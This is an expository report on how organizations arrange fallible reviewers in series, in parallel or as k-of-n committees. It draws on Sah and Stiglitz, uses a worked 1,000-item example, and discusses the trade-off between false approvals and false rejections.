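# Serial and parallel review: how the arrangement of reviewers trades false approvals against false rejections

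## Review stages and the two errors they make

Organizations use review to decide whether to grant a loan, publish a manuscript, merge a code change or launch a spacecraft. Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and a common remedy is to add another reviewer. The effect depends on how the organization combines the reviewers' decisions. If every reviewer must approve an item, fewer bad items pass, but the organization also rejects more good ones. If one approval is enough, more good items pass, but so do more bad ones.

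The economists Sah and Stiglitz gave this problem its standard form in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985). By "architecture" they meant who in an organization judges what, who reports to whom, and whose decision is final. They assumed that people who judge projects make mistakes. If reviewers never made mistakes, an organization would accept the profitable projects and reject the rest under any arrangement.

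### Items, reviewers and errors

An item is anything up for a yes-or-no decision. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, list a claim to certify, a solution to approve, a piece of code to merge and an answer to release. A reviewer is a person, an office or a machine that examines the item and approves or refuses it. An item is good if the organization would accept it knowing fully how it will turn out, and bad otherwise. Real projects range from excellent to ruinous, but two classes are enough to show most of what follows.

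Reviewers can make a false approval, which is accepting a bad item, or a false rejection, which is refusing a good one. The literature labels these errors "type I" and "type II", but papers differ on which is which. In Sah and Stiglitz's work, type I means false rejection. Li and Hai study what they call the canonical screening problem of Sah and Stiglitz, but in their appendix type I means false approval. Both usages are correct, because a type I error in statistics is the rejection of a true hypothesis. It is therefore a false rejection if one starts by presuming that a project is good, and a false approval if one presumes that it is bad. To avoid confusion, the rest of this report uses only "false approval" and "false rejection".

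A reviewer approves a good item with probability p1 and a bad item with probability p2. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, require only that p1 be greater than p2, so that the reviewer does better than a coin toss. Reviewers make mistakes, according to Sah (1991) in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, because people have time to extract only part of the relevant information, a slower and better decision may come too late to be useful, and people have biases they do not notice.

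A reviewer has some control over the two probabilities. Suppose the reviewer observes each item's worth with some random error and approves the item if its observed worth exceeds a cutoff. With a higher cutoff, the reviewer approves fewer bad items but also fewer good ones, so p1 and p2 both fall. To raise p1 while lowering p2, the reviewer needs better information, which costs more in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

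Judging a reviewer or an arrangement of reviewers requires two more quantities. The base rate is the share of items that are bad before review. The cost ratio c is the cost of one false approval divided by the cost of one false rejection. If c is 20, the organization would accept losing 20 good items to keep out one bad one. Li and Hai suggest estimating the base rate from past cases with known outcomes. The cost ratio is usually harder to estimate, partly because nobody learns what a rejected project would have achieved.

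### One reviewer and 1,000 items

All comparisons use the same numerical example. An organization receives 1,000 items, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad, so the base rate is 5 percent. One reviewer judges them all, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.2. The average results are as follows.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 855 | 95 (false rejections) | 950 |
| Bad items | 10 (false approvals) | 40 | 50 |
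| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops four in five bad items, which reduces the share of bad items among those accepted from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. But about 70 percent of the rejected items are good. Although the reviewer errs less often on good items (one in ten) than on bad ones (one in five), good items are so much more common that false rejections outnumber false approvals by 95 to 10.

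Whether review is worthwhile depends on c. If one false rejection costs 1 unit, the reviewer's mistakes cost 95 + 10c, while accepting everything would cost 50c and refusing everything would cost 950. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, review is therefore better than accepting everything when c is above about 2.4, and better than refusing everything when c is below 85.5. When c is above 9.5, the 10 false approvals cost more in total than the 95 false rejections.

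Li and Hai combine the base rate and the cost ratio c into one number, the odds that an item is bad multiplied by c. They recommend strict rules where this number is far above one, which they expect at safety reviews and deployment gates, and permissive rules where it is far below one, as in a first sorting of ideas. With 50 bad items to 950 good ones, the odds are 1 to 19, so the number reaches one only if a false approval does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. People who argue for strict rules by citing the harm a bad item can do often leave out how rare bad items are.

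### Serial, parallel and k-of-n review

In serial review, an item passes only if every reviewer in a chain approves it, so each reviewer holds a veto. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. For example, a company might send a proposed product to its technical staff, then to marketing and then to finance, and drop it as soon as one of them refuses. Sah thought that this procedure could make it too hard for unfamiliar ideas to pass, since reviewers find them hard to assess and to explain to one another.

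In parallel review, which Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and an item refused by one reviewer can go to another. Academic publishing works this way when an author submits a rejected manuscript to another journal. Sah's example is the 1973 paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes on the pricing of options, which became a foundation of modern finance. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* both rejected it before the latter reversed its decision. If there had been only one economics journal, and it had stood by its rejection, the paper might never have been published. The example favors parallel review, because weak papers get the same second chance but people don't tell stories about them.

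Under a k-of-n rule, an item passes if at least k of its n reviewers approve it. A hiring committee of five that appoints a candidate on three votes uses a 3-of-5 rule. Setting k to n gives the serial rule, setting it to 1 gives the parallel rule, and other values fall between the two. The number k is the approval threshold, which is different from a reviewer's cutoff, or how good an item must look for that reviewer to approve it. If each reviewer independently approves an item with probability p, the serial rule accepts it with probability pⁿ and the parallel rule with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p strictly between 0 and 1 and any n above 1, the serial probability is lower than p and the parallel probability is higher. This holds for good and bad items alike, so compared with a single reviewer, the serial rule makes fewer false approvals but more false rejections, and the parallel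 rule does the opposite.

A chain and a unanimous committee accept the same items under these assumptions, but a chain takes less work. Every committee member examines every item, while later reviewers in a chain see only what earlier ones have approved. Sah and Stiglitz also assumed that reviewers pass on only a verdict, without the observations behind it. This is an extreme case of a real difficulty, since people seldom convey everything that led them to a judgement.

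Most organizations mix these forms. For example, review is serial within large firms that may each need several signatures to launch a product, but it is parallel across the market because one firm can launch a product that a rival refused.

### Approving a launch and passing on a warning

An organization chart does not show which rule is in force. Suppose an engineer working on a rocket launch reports through three managers, each senior to the last, to an official who decides whether to launch. Under one procedure, all three managers must sign before the launch can go ahead, so any manager who sees a fault can stop the launch by refusing to sign. Under another, the launch goes ahead as scheduled unless an objection reaches the official. The engineer's objection has to go through the same three managers, any of whom can fail to pass it on.

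Both procedures require all three managers to agree, in the approval chain to let the launch proceed and in the warning chain to stop it. One doubtful manager can therefore stop the launch in the approval chain, while one complacent manager can keep it going in the warning chain. A manager's silence blocks the launch in the approval chain but permits it in the warning chain.

In the standing example, each manager mistakes a bad launch for a good one with probability 0.2. Under the approval chain, a bad launch goes ahead only if all three managers make that mistake, which happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Under the warning chain, each manager recognizes the danger and passes the objection on with probability 0.8, so the objection reaches the official with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Even if the engineer always objects and the official always heeds an objection that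 arrives, the bad launch goes ahead about 49 percent of the time. The approval chain is more likely to block a good launch. It clears one about 73 percent of the time, whereas a mistaken objection in the warning chain gets past all three managers only once in a thousand times.

The warning chain is a parallel rule for approving the launch, because the launch goes ahead if any one level thinks it acceptable. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general form of this result for two reviewers. They show that hierarchy and polyarchy swap results when projects are accepted unless vetoed, rather than accepted only if approved. A hierarchy in which a veto takes effect only if both levels impose it accepts exactly the projects that a polyarchy of approvals accepts. They add that two independent firms can each approve projects without communicating. A lower office whose veto requires confirmation, however, has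 to inform the office above, and the arrangement depends on that message getting through.

A warning can get lost on its way up through an organization with many levels of review. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, describe the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, wanted to postpone the launch because they distrusted the rubber seals in the boosters. According to Landau and Chisholm, the engineers' objection never reached the NASA official who made the final decision. Their account is a brief part of a polemic against efficiency drives and omits most of the steps between the engineers and that official, but it is enough to show that this can happen.

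They also repeat a story from the journalist Tom Wicker about the Vietnam War. Dean Rusk, then the American Secretary of State, telephoned the consul in Hue to ask whether Buddhists had taken over the city's radio station, as the *New York Times* had reported. The consul denied it. He later admitted to Wicker that the report was true, and explained that the way Rusk asked had made clear which answer he wanted. The anecdote is second-hand, but it points to a problem that p1 and p2 do not capture, because the consul judged the situation correctly but withheld the truth. Where subordinates have reason to do the same, the calculation above makes the warning chain look more reliable than it is.

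One remedy is to give warnings more than one path up the hierarchy. Landau and Chisholm praise Franklin Roosevelt for checking official channels against unofficial ones and for letting his agencies' jurisdictions overlap, which his critics took for sloppy administration. In the launch example, adding a second, fully separate line of three managers would cut the chance that a bad launch goes ahead from about 49 percent to about 24 percent, because both lines would have to stop the objection.

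### Where the question came from

The idea that several unreliable parts can make a reliable whole came from engineering. Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes that kept failing. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the remedy to a 1956 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and trusting the result that most of them gave. Duplication helps because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If one part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, and a second part that can do its work fails independently with the same probability, both fail with probability 0.00000001.

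Edward Moore and Claude Shannon worked on a closely related problem with relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. A relay can make two errors, failing to close when it should or closing when it should not. Two relays in series carry current only if both close, which guards against a relay that closes wrongly. Two in parallel carry current if either closes, which guards against a relay that stays open. Sah and Stiglitz took their comparison of reviewers in series and in parallel from the design of such circuits. In Sah's summary, the Moore–Shannon theorem shows that enough components with some capacity to perform can form a completely reliable system. He doubted that the theorem was of much use to organizations, because complete reliability takes an infinite number of components, and because people, unlike relays, also garble what they pass on to one another.

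The political scientist Martin Landau brought redundancy into the study of government in 1969 with his article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Reformers of public administration generally regarded two offices doing the same work as waste. Landau answered with the example of an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could fall back on other features of the aircraft. He added that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," error "could not be detected," in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

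Landau's argument was about error in general and did not separate false approvals from false rejections. This omission is easy to miss in the airliner example, because a spare means of steering helps when the rudder fails and does little harm the rest of the time. A second licensing office, however, can reduce one error while increasing the other. If applicants need the consent of both offices, fewer bad licences are issued, but more deserving applicants are refused. If the consent of either office is enough, deserving applicants are less likely to be refused, but more bad licences get through. Both designs are redundant in Landau's sense. The political scientist Larry Heimann later added the distinction between the two errors to Landau's argument, in his work on NASA.

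## Two reviewers in series or in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared a hierarchy of a lower and a higher bureau with a polyarchy of two firms. In the polyarchy, each project arrives at random at one firm and goes to the other only if the first refuses it, and no firm examines a project twice. All the reviewers are equally skilled and both organizations face the same projects, so any difference in results comes from the arrangement.

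### What to do with a mixed verdict

If two reviewers judge independently and each approves a given project with probability p, serial review accepts it with probability p² and parallel review with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The gap is

1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p(1 − p).

This gap is also the probability that the two reviewers disagree. Suppose both reviewers examine every project. If they agree, the outcome is the same under either arrangement. If they disagree, serial review refuses the project and parallel review accepts it. An organization choosing between the arrangements is therefore deciding what to do with projects that split the reviewers. According to Sah and Stiglitz, it should accept these projects if they are profitable on average and refuse them if they are not.

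In the standing example, the verdicts of two reviewers divide as follows.

| | Both approve | Mixed | Both refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 769.5 | 171 | 9.5 | 950 |
| Bad items | 2 | 16 | 32 | 50 |

Serial review makes about 180 false rejections and 2 false approvals. Parallel review makes about 10 false rejections and 18 false approvals.

A single reviewer's 95 false rejections and 10 false approvals each lie exactly halfway between the counts for the two arrangements, because p is always the average of p² and 1 − (1 − p)². So if second reviews took no work, at least one of the arrangements would do at least as well as a lone reviewer. But they do take work, and the amount differs. In series, the higher bureau has to examine the 865 items that the lower one approved, while in parallel only the 135 refused items need a second review.

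### Which arrangement earns more

Let G be the number of good projects and B the number of bad ones. Accepting a good project earns 1 unit, which is also what the organization forgoes if it rejects one, and accepting a bad project loses c units. The extra profit from parallel review is then the profit on good projects with mixed verdicts, minus the loss on bad ones:

2[G·p1(1 − p1) − c·B·p2(1 − p2)].

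Parallel review does better when more projects are good or c is lower. In the standing example the expression comes to 171 − 16c, so parallel review is better as long as a false approval does less than about 10.7 times as much harm as a false rejection. If it does 5 times as much, the mistakes do 99.5 units of harm in parallel and 190.5 in series. If it does 20 times as much, they do 369.5 in parallel and 220.5 in series. Li and Hai choose between strict and permissive rules using the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by c. At the break-even point this number is about 0.56, so these reviewers should switch to serial review before it reaches one.

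Sah and Stiglitz single out the case of equal numbers and equal stakes, where G = B and c = 1. The expression then simplifies to

2G(p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2).

Since p1 is greater than p2, parallel review earns more when p1 + p2 is below one, that is, when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project (1 − p1) than to accept a bad one (p2). Such reviewers reject many good projects, and a second chance recovers many of them. In a 1984 draft, Sah and Stiglitz explain the result by noting that p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Two reviewers disagree most often about projects that each has about an even chance of accepting. If those are mainly the good projects, the organization should accept projects that only one of them approves.

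The rule about error rates is easy to misapply because an organization that knows how accurate its reviewers are also needs to know the base rate and the stakes to arrange them sensibly. The reviewers in the standing example reject 10 percent of good items and accept 20 percent of bad ones. With 500 good and 500 bad items and c = 1, they should work in series because they would disagree on 90 good items and 160 bad ones. With 950 good items and 50 bad ones, the same reviewers should work in parallel unless c is above 10.7.

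Real projects vary in value across a whole range, so Sah and Stiglitz assume that the probability of approval rises linearly with a project's value. If the values are distributed symmetrically around zero, parallel review earns more when the average project has less than a 50% chance of passing one reviewer, and serial review earns more when that chance is above 50%. A higher average value again favors parallel review. They find that without such restrictions, a worse set of projects can shift the comparison toward either arrangement.

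### Reviewers who choose their own cutoffs

These calculations hold p1 and p2 fixed while the projects or the arrangement change. Sah and Stiglitz caution against this assumption because reviewers who face a larger share of bad projects would probably become stricter. They therefore let each reviewer choose a cutoff based on how the organization works.

The arrangement affects which projects a reviewer sees. Each firm in the polyarchy receives half of the new projects plus whatever the other firm has refused, and cannot tell new projects from refused ones. In the standing example, each firm reviews about 522 good projects and 45 bad ones, so 7.9 percent are bad, compared with 5 percent of new projects. The higher bureau in the hierarchy sees only projects that the lower bureau has approved, of which 1.2 percent are bad. A firm's approval is also final, while the lower bureau knows that the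 higher bureau will check its approvals.

Parallel reviewers therefore have reason to be stricter. Sah and Stiglitz prove that parallel reviewers set a higher cutoff than serial reviewers, provided that both serial reviewers use the same cutoff and that the best cutoffs do not lie at either end of the useful range. As evidence, they mention that firms often demand an expected return above 20 percent although their actual average return is much lower. They give no data for this, and a firm might also set a high hurdle because it distrusts its staff's optimistic forecasts.

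Once cutoffs depend on the arrangement, the simple ranking of errors may no longer hold. Two strict firms may accept fewer bad projects than two lenient bureaus, or reject more good ones. The arrangement that earns more can also change, as Sah and Stiglitz show with an example in which all observation errors within certain limits are equally likely.

Suppose a good project is worth 1 unit, a bad one loses 1 unit, and a reviewer's observation can be off by up to 2 units in either direction. A good project then appears to be worth between −1 and 3, and a bad one between −3 and 1. With a cutoff of 0, a reviewer approves 75 percent of good projects and 25 percent of bad ones. A cutoff of 1 rejects every bad project and half of the good ones, while a cutoff of −1 approves every good project and half of the bad ones. The table gives the total profit from 1,000 projects, first with all cutoffs fixed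 at 0 and then with the cutoffs that follow from Sah and Stiglitz's solution.

| Projects | Serial, cutoff 0 | Parallel, cutoff 0 | Serial, chosen cutoffs | Parallel, chosen cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 good, 800 bad | 62.5 | −162.5 | 100 | 150 |
| 800 good, 200 bad | 437.5 | 662.5 | 750 | 650 |

When most projects are bad, serial review does better if the cutoffs are fixed, as the formula above predicts, but parallel review does better if the cutoffs can be chosen. Both firms then raise their cutoffs to 1, which no bad project can clear, so giving rejected projects a second review carries no risk. In parallel review, the first reviewer accepts 100 of the 200 good projects and the second accepts half of the rest, for a total of 150. In the hierarchy, a second strict bureau would only reject half of the good projects that the first had accepted. The hierarchy does best with one strict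 bureau and another that approves everything it receives from the strict one, which is equivalent to a single reviewer.

When most projects are good, the same reasoning favors serial review. Every reviewer lowers the cutoff to −1, which all good projects pass, so a second check can remove bad projects without losing any good ones. Of the 200 bad projects, 50 pass both bureaus in series, while 150 pass at least one of the two firms in parallel.

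In the last column, with 800 good projects, two firms that choose their own cutoffs earn 650 units between them, less than the 662.5 they would earn with cutoffs fixed at 0. Each firm lowers its cutoff to win good projects, ignoring that the other firm would have accepted many of them anyway. Sah and Stiglitz call this kind of effect an externality, meaning that part of the consequence of a firm's choice falls on someone else. A planner who set one common cutoff for both firms would choose −1/3 and earn about 667 units, which is still less than the hierarchy earns.

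### How far the reversal holds

The reversal depends heavily on the assumption that errors have a limit. If a reviewer can occasionally mistake a terrible project for an excellent one, no cutoff stops every bad project, and second chances let some of them in. Later work confirms that the result is not general. Gehrig, Régibeau and Rockett (2000), in *Project evaluation and organizational form*, studied research projects that cut a firm's costs and let the organization choose every cutoff. They found, contrary to Sah and Stiglitz, that the better arrangement depends on the curvature of the screening function, which gives the probability that a reviewer approves a project of a given worth. They also found cases where an organization does better if its two reviewers use different cutoffs.

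Visser (2000), in *Organizational Communication Structure and Performance*, assumed rational reviewers who differ from one another and found that hierarchies do better in tough environments and polyarchies do better in friendly ones. This is closer to the result with fixed cutoffs than to the uniform-error example. He also concluded that hierarchies can be too strict from society's point of view. If one counts the value of the profitable projects an organization rejects, a single reviewer can do better than a hierarchy.

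The assumption that both bureaus use the same cutoff is also doubtful. *Communication In Organizations* cites a result by the economist W. T. H. Koh that the second reviewer in a hierarchy of two should use a lower cutoff, because any project that reaches the second reviewer has already been approved once. But *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* shows that if the organization can choose both the number of reviewers and the number of approvals it requires, the best cutoff depends only on the reviewers' expertise, not on their arrangement. Reviewers have to adjust their cutoffs when the organization can't choose those numbers freely.

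In practice, the choice depends on whether reviewers can and do adjust their cutoffs. An office that must apply a fixed checklist or legal standard is closer to the fixed-cutoff case, where having many bad items is a reason for serial review. Investors who set their own hurdle are closer to the adjustable-cutoff case, though they would need to know how large their errors can be before relying on the uniform-error result.

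Better information could relieve some of these problems. For example, if each firm labeled the projects it refused, the other could apply a separate cutoff to them. But labeling has a cost, and firms may not want to do it. In a hierarchy, labeling would be pointless because nobody looks at refused projects again.

### Accuracy and the order of reviewers

Reviewers can also spend more to judge more accurately. Sah and Stiglitz argue that parallel firms overestimate the return on this spending, because a rival would have accepted some of the good projects that a more careful firm finds. A hierarchy has to decide which bureau should review more carefully. Careful work at the lower bureau improves the set of projects that reaches the higher bureau, but it costs more because the lower bureau examines every project. Sah and Stiglitz could not say in general which arrangement would have more accurate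 reviewers.

Leaving costs aside, the order of two unequal reviewers makes no difference when the organization judges each project on its own merits. A project that must pass reviewers with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 passes with probability 0.63 whoever goes first. But Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, point out that many organizations have to pick the best of several candidates instead. A firm with one vacancy has to compare its applicants, whereas it could judge each one separately if it had unlimited vacancies.

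Ficco and Karamychev prove that if the two reviewers cannot share their observations, a hierarchy that picks one candidate does better with the more accurate reviewer first. Suppose each reviewer rates every candidate high or low. A candidate whom the accurate reviewer rates high and the other rates low is a better choice than one with the opposite ratings. If the accurate reviewer goes first and forwards only the high-rated candidates, nobody who should have won drops out, and the hierarchy does as well as if the reviewers had shared everything they saw. If the less accurate reviewer goes first, that reviewer may discard the candidate whom the accurate one would have rated high. Many organizations save their best judges for the final stage. Ficco and Karamychev accept that this may still be sensible if accurate reviewing is expensive, since the final stage has fewer candidates to examine.

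### Approvals and vetoes

Hierarchy and polyarchy swap results, as in the launch example, when every project goes ahead unless vetoed. If either of two offices can stop a project, it survives only when both let it through, with probability p². If both offices must veto a project to stop it, it survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Sah and Stiglitz add that each veto procedure takes as many evaluations as the approval procedure it matches.

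The four procedures differ in what the offices have to tell one another.

| Procedure | A project goes ahead | Probability | Message required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of approvals | if both approve | p² | The lower office forwards its approvals |
| Polyarchy of vetoes | unless either one vetoes | p² | Each office reports its vetoes to the other |
| Polyarchy of approvals | if either one approves | 1 − (1 − p)² | None |
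| Hierarchy of vetoes | unless both veto | 1 − (1 − p)² | The lower office forwards its vetoes |

The equivalence holds only if coordination takes no resources. Where communication takes a lot of resources or is unreliable, a polyarchy of approvals has an advantage because it doesn't need coordination.

### Markets and bureaucracies

Sah and Stiglitz wanted to compare economic systems, so they used the polyarchy to represent a market and the hierarchy to represent a state bureaucracy. Economists had long debated whether the difference between these systems matters. One well-known argument, named after Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and Fred Taylor, held that a socialist economy that used prices would behave essentially like a capitalist one. Sah and Stiglitz reply that the models behind this argument left out what distinguishes the two systems, including the mistakes people make when they choose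 projects.

Sah and Stiglitz thought that unprofitable ideas usually outnumber profitable ones. This favors the market in the uniform-error example, and in their 1984 draft they wrote that the conditions under which polyarchies do better seemed the more plausible ones. That claim is no longer in the abstract of the 1985 revision, though in the text they still draw the same lesson from the example. But a preponderance of bad ideas is a weak reason to prefer markets, because it favors the bureaucracy if cutoffs stay fixed, and Visser's result suggests that it may do so even when reviewers are rational.

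Two further arguments do not depend on the example. First, with the same cutoffs, a hierarchy accepts fewer projects than a polyarchy, so it has to offer inventors a larger reward for each accepted project to get the same effort. Second, Sah and Stiglitz suppose that each manager in a polyarchy picks his own successor, while the head of a hierarchy picks both his own successor and his subordinate's. The hierarchy is then more likely to have two competent managers, but also more likely to have two incompetent ones. If average output were the same, a society that dislikes risk would prefer the polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz suspect, but do not prove, that bankruptcy would strengthen the case for polyarchy by removing badly run firms.

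The model leaves out the time that extra levels of review take, and it leaves out incentives, which economists had already written about at length. It also assumes that projects do not affect one another. Sah and Stiglitz concede that the case for hierarchy may be stronger where one firm's project changes the profits of another's.

Sah and Stiglitz call it misleading at best to argue that a hierarchy can never do worse than independent firms because it can always decentralize itself, whereas they cannot turn themselves into a hierarchy. A head office with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when necessary, and must gather the information to know when that is. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make the hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy. If head office keeps checking what its divisions approve, they are still lower bureaus in a hierarchy.

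## How many reviewers, and how many must agree

An organization with two reviewers only has to decide whether to approve items they disagree on, but one with more must choose both the number of reviewers, n, and the number who must approve, k. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies these choices together with the cost of reviewing. It again assumes that reviewers are equally skilled and independent, but it holds p1 and p2 fixed. If reviewers tend to miss the same faults, adding more of them helps less than the figures below suggest.

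### How long a chain should be

Suppose a chain already has n reviewers. Of the G good items, G·p1ⁿ pass all of them, and one more reviewer would refuse a share 1 − p1 of these. Of the B bad items, B·p2ⁿ pass, and the extra reviewer would catch a share 1 − p2. Leaving aside pay, the extra reviewer is worth having if

c·B·p2ⁿ(1 − p2) > G·p1ⁿ(1 − p1),

which is the same as

c > (G/B) · (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) · (p1/p2)ⁿ.

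Only the last factor depends on n, so each additional reviewer requires a cost ratio p1/p2 times as high as the previous reviewer did. In the standing example, p1/p2 is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the right-hand side is 2.375 × 4.5ⁿ.

| Reviewer added to the chain | Extra false rejections | False approvals prevented | Pays if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Second | 85.5 | 8 | 10.7 |
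| Third | 77 | 1.6 | 48 |
| Fourth | 69 | 0.32 | 216 |

The requirement rises so fast because the first few reviewers in a chain remove nearly all the bad items but leave most of the good ones. The fourth reviewer receives about 693 items, of which on average 0.4 are bad, and still refuses a tenth of the good ones. An organization that adds a fourth reviewer to be safe is acting as if approving one bad item did more harm than losing 216 good ones.

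Sah and Stiglitz summarize the quality of the projects in a parameter β, which is the odds that a project is bad multiplied by c. It is the same number that Li and Hai use to choose between strict and permissive rules, and in the standing example it equals c/19. At β = 1, accepting every project without review would break even. Treating n as a continuous variable, the best length of a chain with costless reviews is

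n = ln(β · ln p2 / ln p1) / ln(p1/p2).

For c = 20 this gives 1.8 reviewers, and for c = 100 it gives 2.9. The exact answers in whole reviewers are two and three, as the table shows.

Reviews also take time and money. If each one costs a hundredth of what a good item is worth, a second, third and fourth reviewer in a chain are worth adding only when c exceeds about 12, 53 and 238 respectively. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a higher cost per review shortens the best chain and reduces the best number of parallel reviewers. A better set of projects calls for a shorter chain but more parallel reviewers. In the standing example, a second parallel reviewer is worth adding if c is below 10.7, and a third only if c is below about 1.3.

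### Two approvals out of three

Serial and parallel arrangements each reduce one type of error but increase the other. A committee that requires more than one approval, but not unanimity, can sometimes reduce both.

If n reviewers each approve an item with probability p, the probability that exactly j of them approve is C(n, j)·pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. The committee accepts the item if j is at least k, so its probability of acceptance is the sum of these terms from j = k to j = n. For two approvals out of three the sum is

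3p²(1 − p) + p³.

A good item passes with probability 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972, and a bad one with probability 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104. Out of 1,000 items, the committee makes about 27 false rejections and 5 false approvals, compared with 95 and 10 for one reviewer. The committee makes either error only if at least two members judge the item wrongly.

This double gain requires p1 to be above one half and p2 below it. A majority rule makes the reviewers' more common decision even more common, so if each reviewer approved only 40 percent of good items, a two-of-three rule would accept 35 percent of them.

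### Choosing the threshold

Sah shows how to find the best threshold, k. After the votes are in, the organization can work out how likely the item is to be good, and it should accept the item if the expected profit is positive. The best k is the smallest number of approvals that makes the expected profit positive.

In the standing example, the odds that an item is good start at 19 to 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by p1/p2, or 4.5, and each refusal divides them by (1 − p2)/(1 − p1), or 8. The organization should accept the item if the resulting odds exceed c.

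| Approvals out of three | Odds that the item is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,731 |

Two approvals are therefore the best requirement for any c between about 1.3 and 48. Over this range, if reviews cost nothing, the two-of-three committee does better than every chain and every parallel arrangement, however many reviewers they have. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, reach a similar conclusion from their own model, in which an organization can do best with a structure more permissive than a hierarchy and stricter than a polyarchy. They call this surprising because one might expect the relative cost of the errors to favor one extreme or the other. They also present it as contrary to prior work, but intermediate thresholds were already optimal in many cases in Sah and Stiglitz's committees.

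A worse set of projects calls for a higher threshold for the same reason. If more of the projects are bad, each one starts with lower odds of being good and needs more approvals to reach the required odds. A higher c raises the required odds. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best threshold rises with β for a committee of a given size.

They also show that a simple majority is optimal if β is 1 and reviewers are as likely to refuse a good project as to accept a bad one. The threshold should be higher if β is above 1 and reviewers are more likely to accept a bad project than to refuse a good one, and lower if both conditions are reversed. If one condition favors a higher threshold and the other a lower one, this result doesn't settle the matter and the organization has to calculate the threshold. This happens in the standing example when c is below 19, because the reviewers are lenient but accepting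 everything would be profitable.

The approval threshold, k, should rise with committee size, but by less than one vote per added member. If k stays fixed as the committee grows, approval becomes easier because an item has more chances to collect the votes it needs. Raising k by one for each new member would make approval too hard, because it would require as many extra approvals as there are extra reviewers. In the running example, an approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 4.5, and a rejection divides them by 8. These effects balance when about 58 percent of the added reviewers approve, so k should rise by about 0.58 per new member. Sah and Stiglitz show that this increase is always between zero and one. It is exactly one half if the two error rates are equal, and more than one half if reviewers are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. The quality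 of the projects does not affect it.

The table shows the best threshold in the standing example for committees of different sizes.

| Cost ratio c | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Turning one refusal into an approval multiplies the odds by 4.5 × 8 = 36, so the cost ratio c must grow about 36 times to justify requiring one more approval. Even a two-hundredfold increase in c moves the threshold by at most two votes. This helps organizations that know c only roughly. For example, a five-member committee that puts c between 2 and 25 should require three approvals throughout that range.

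The base rate and the stakes have less effect on the best threshold when a committee has more members or better reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz find that if the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members become more accurate. If most projects are bad and the reviewers improve, the committee should therefore relax its threshold, because it can now safely accept more good projects.

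### The work and the delay

Committees need more reading to get these results because every member reads every project. The last column below gives the total harm from both errors when c is 20, with one false rejection counted as 1 unit.

| Arrangement | False rejections | False approvals | Reviews | Harm at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95 | 10 | 1,000 | 295 |
| Two in series | 180.5 | 2 | 1,865 | 220.5 |
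| Three in series | 257 | 0.4 | 2,637 | 265 |
| Two in parallel | 9.5 | 18 | 1,135 | 369.5 |
| Three in parallel | 1 | 24 | 1,177 | 489 |
| Two of three | 27 | 5 | 3,000 | 131 |
| Three of five | 8 | 3 | 5,000 | 66 |

Replacing a chain of two with a two-of-three committee saves about 90 units of harm but takes 1,135 more reviews, so it is worth doing if a review costs less than about 0.08 units. Moving to a three-of-five committee saves another 65 units but takes 2,000 more reviews, so a review would have to cost less than about 0.03 units. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that as reviews become more expensive, both hierarchies and polyarchies improve relative to committees of the same size. If each additional member costs more, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, but the number of approvals falls by less than the number of members.

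An organization can avoid much of the extra reading by showing items to the third member only when the first two disagree. In the running example they disagree on 187 items, so the committee would need 2,187 reviews instead of 3,000 and would accept the same items. However, those 187 items would have to wait for a second round of review.

Sah and Stiglitz treat delay as a cost on every accepted project, proportional to the number of sequential reviews. Delay reduces the present value of the profits and may let a competitor finish first, as in a patent race. Committee members review at the same time, so a committee causes the least delay. A hierarchy causes the most, because each accepted project must wait for every level. A polyarchy falls in between, and each extra reviewer adds less to its delay than the one before. In the running example, a good item that passes a chain of three always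 waits for three reviews, while one accepted by three parallel reviewers waits for 1.1 on average.

This ranking leaves out the time members spend talking to one another. Sah and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that this time grows in proportion to the number of members if each addresses the whole group, but roughly with the square of that number if they talk in pairs. Five members would need 5 statements in the first case and 20 in the second.

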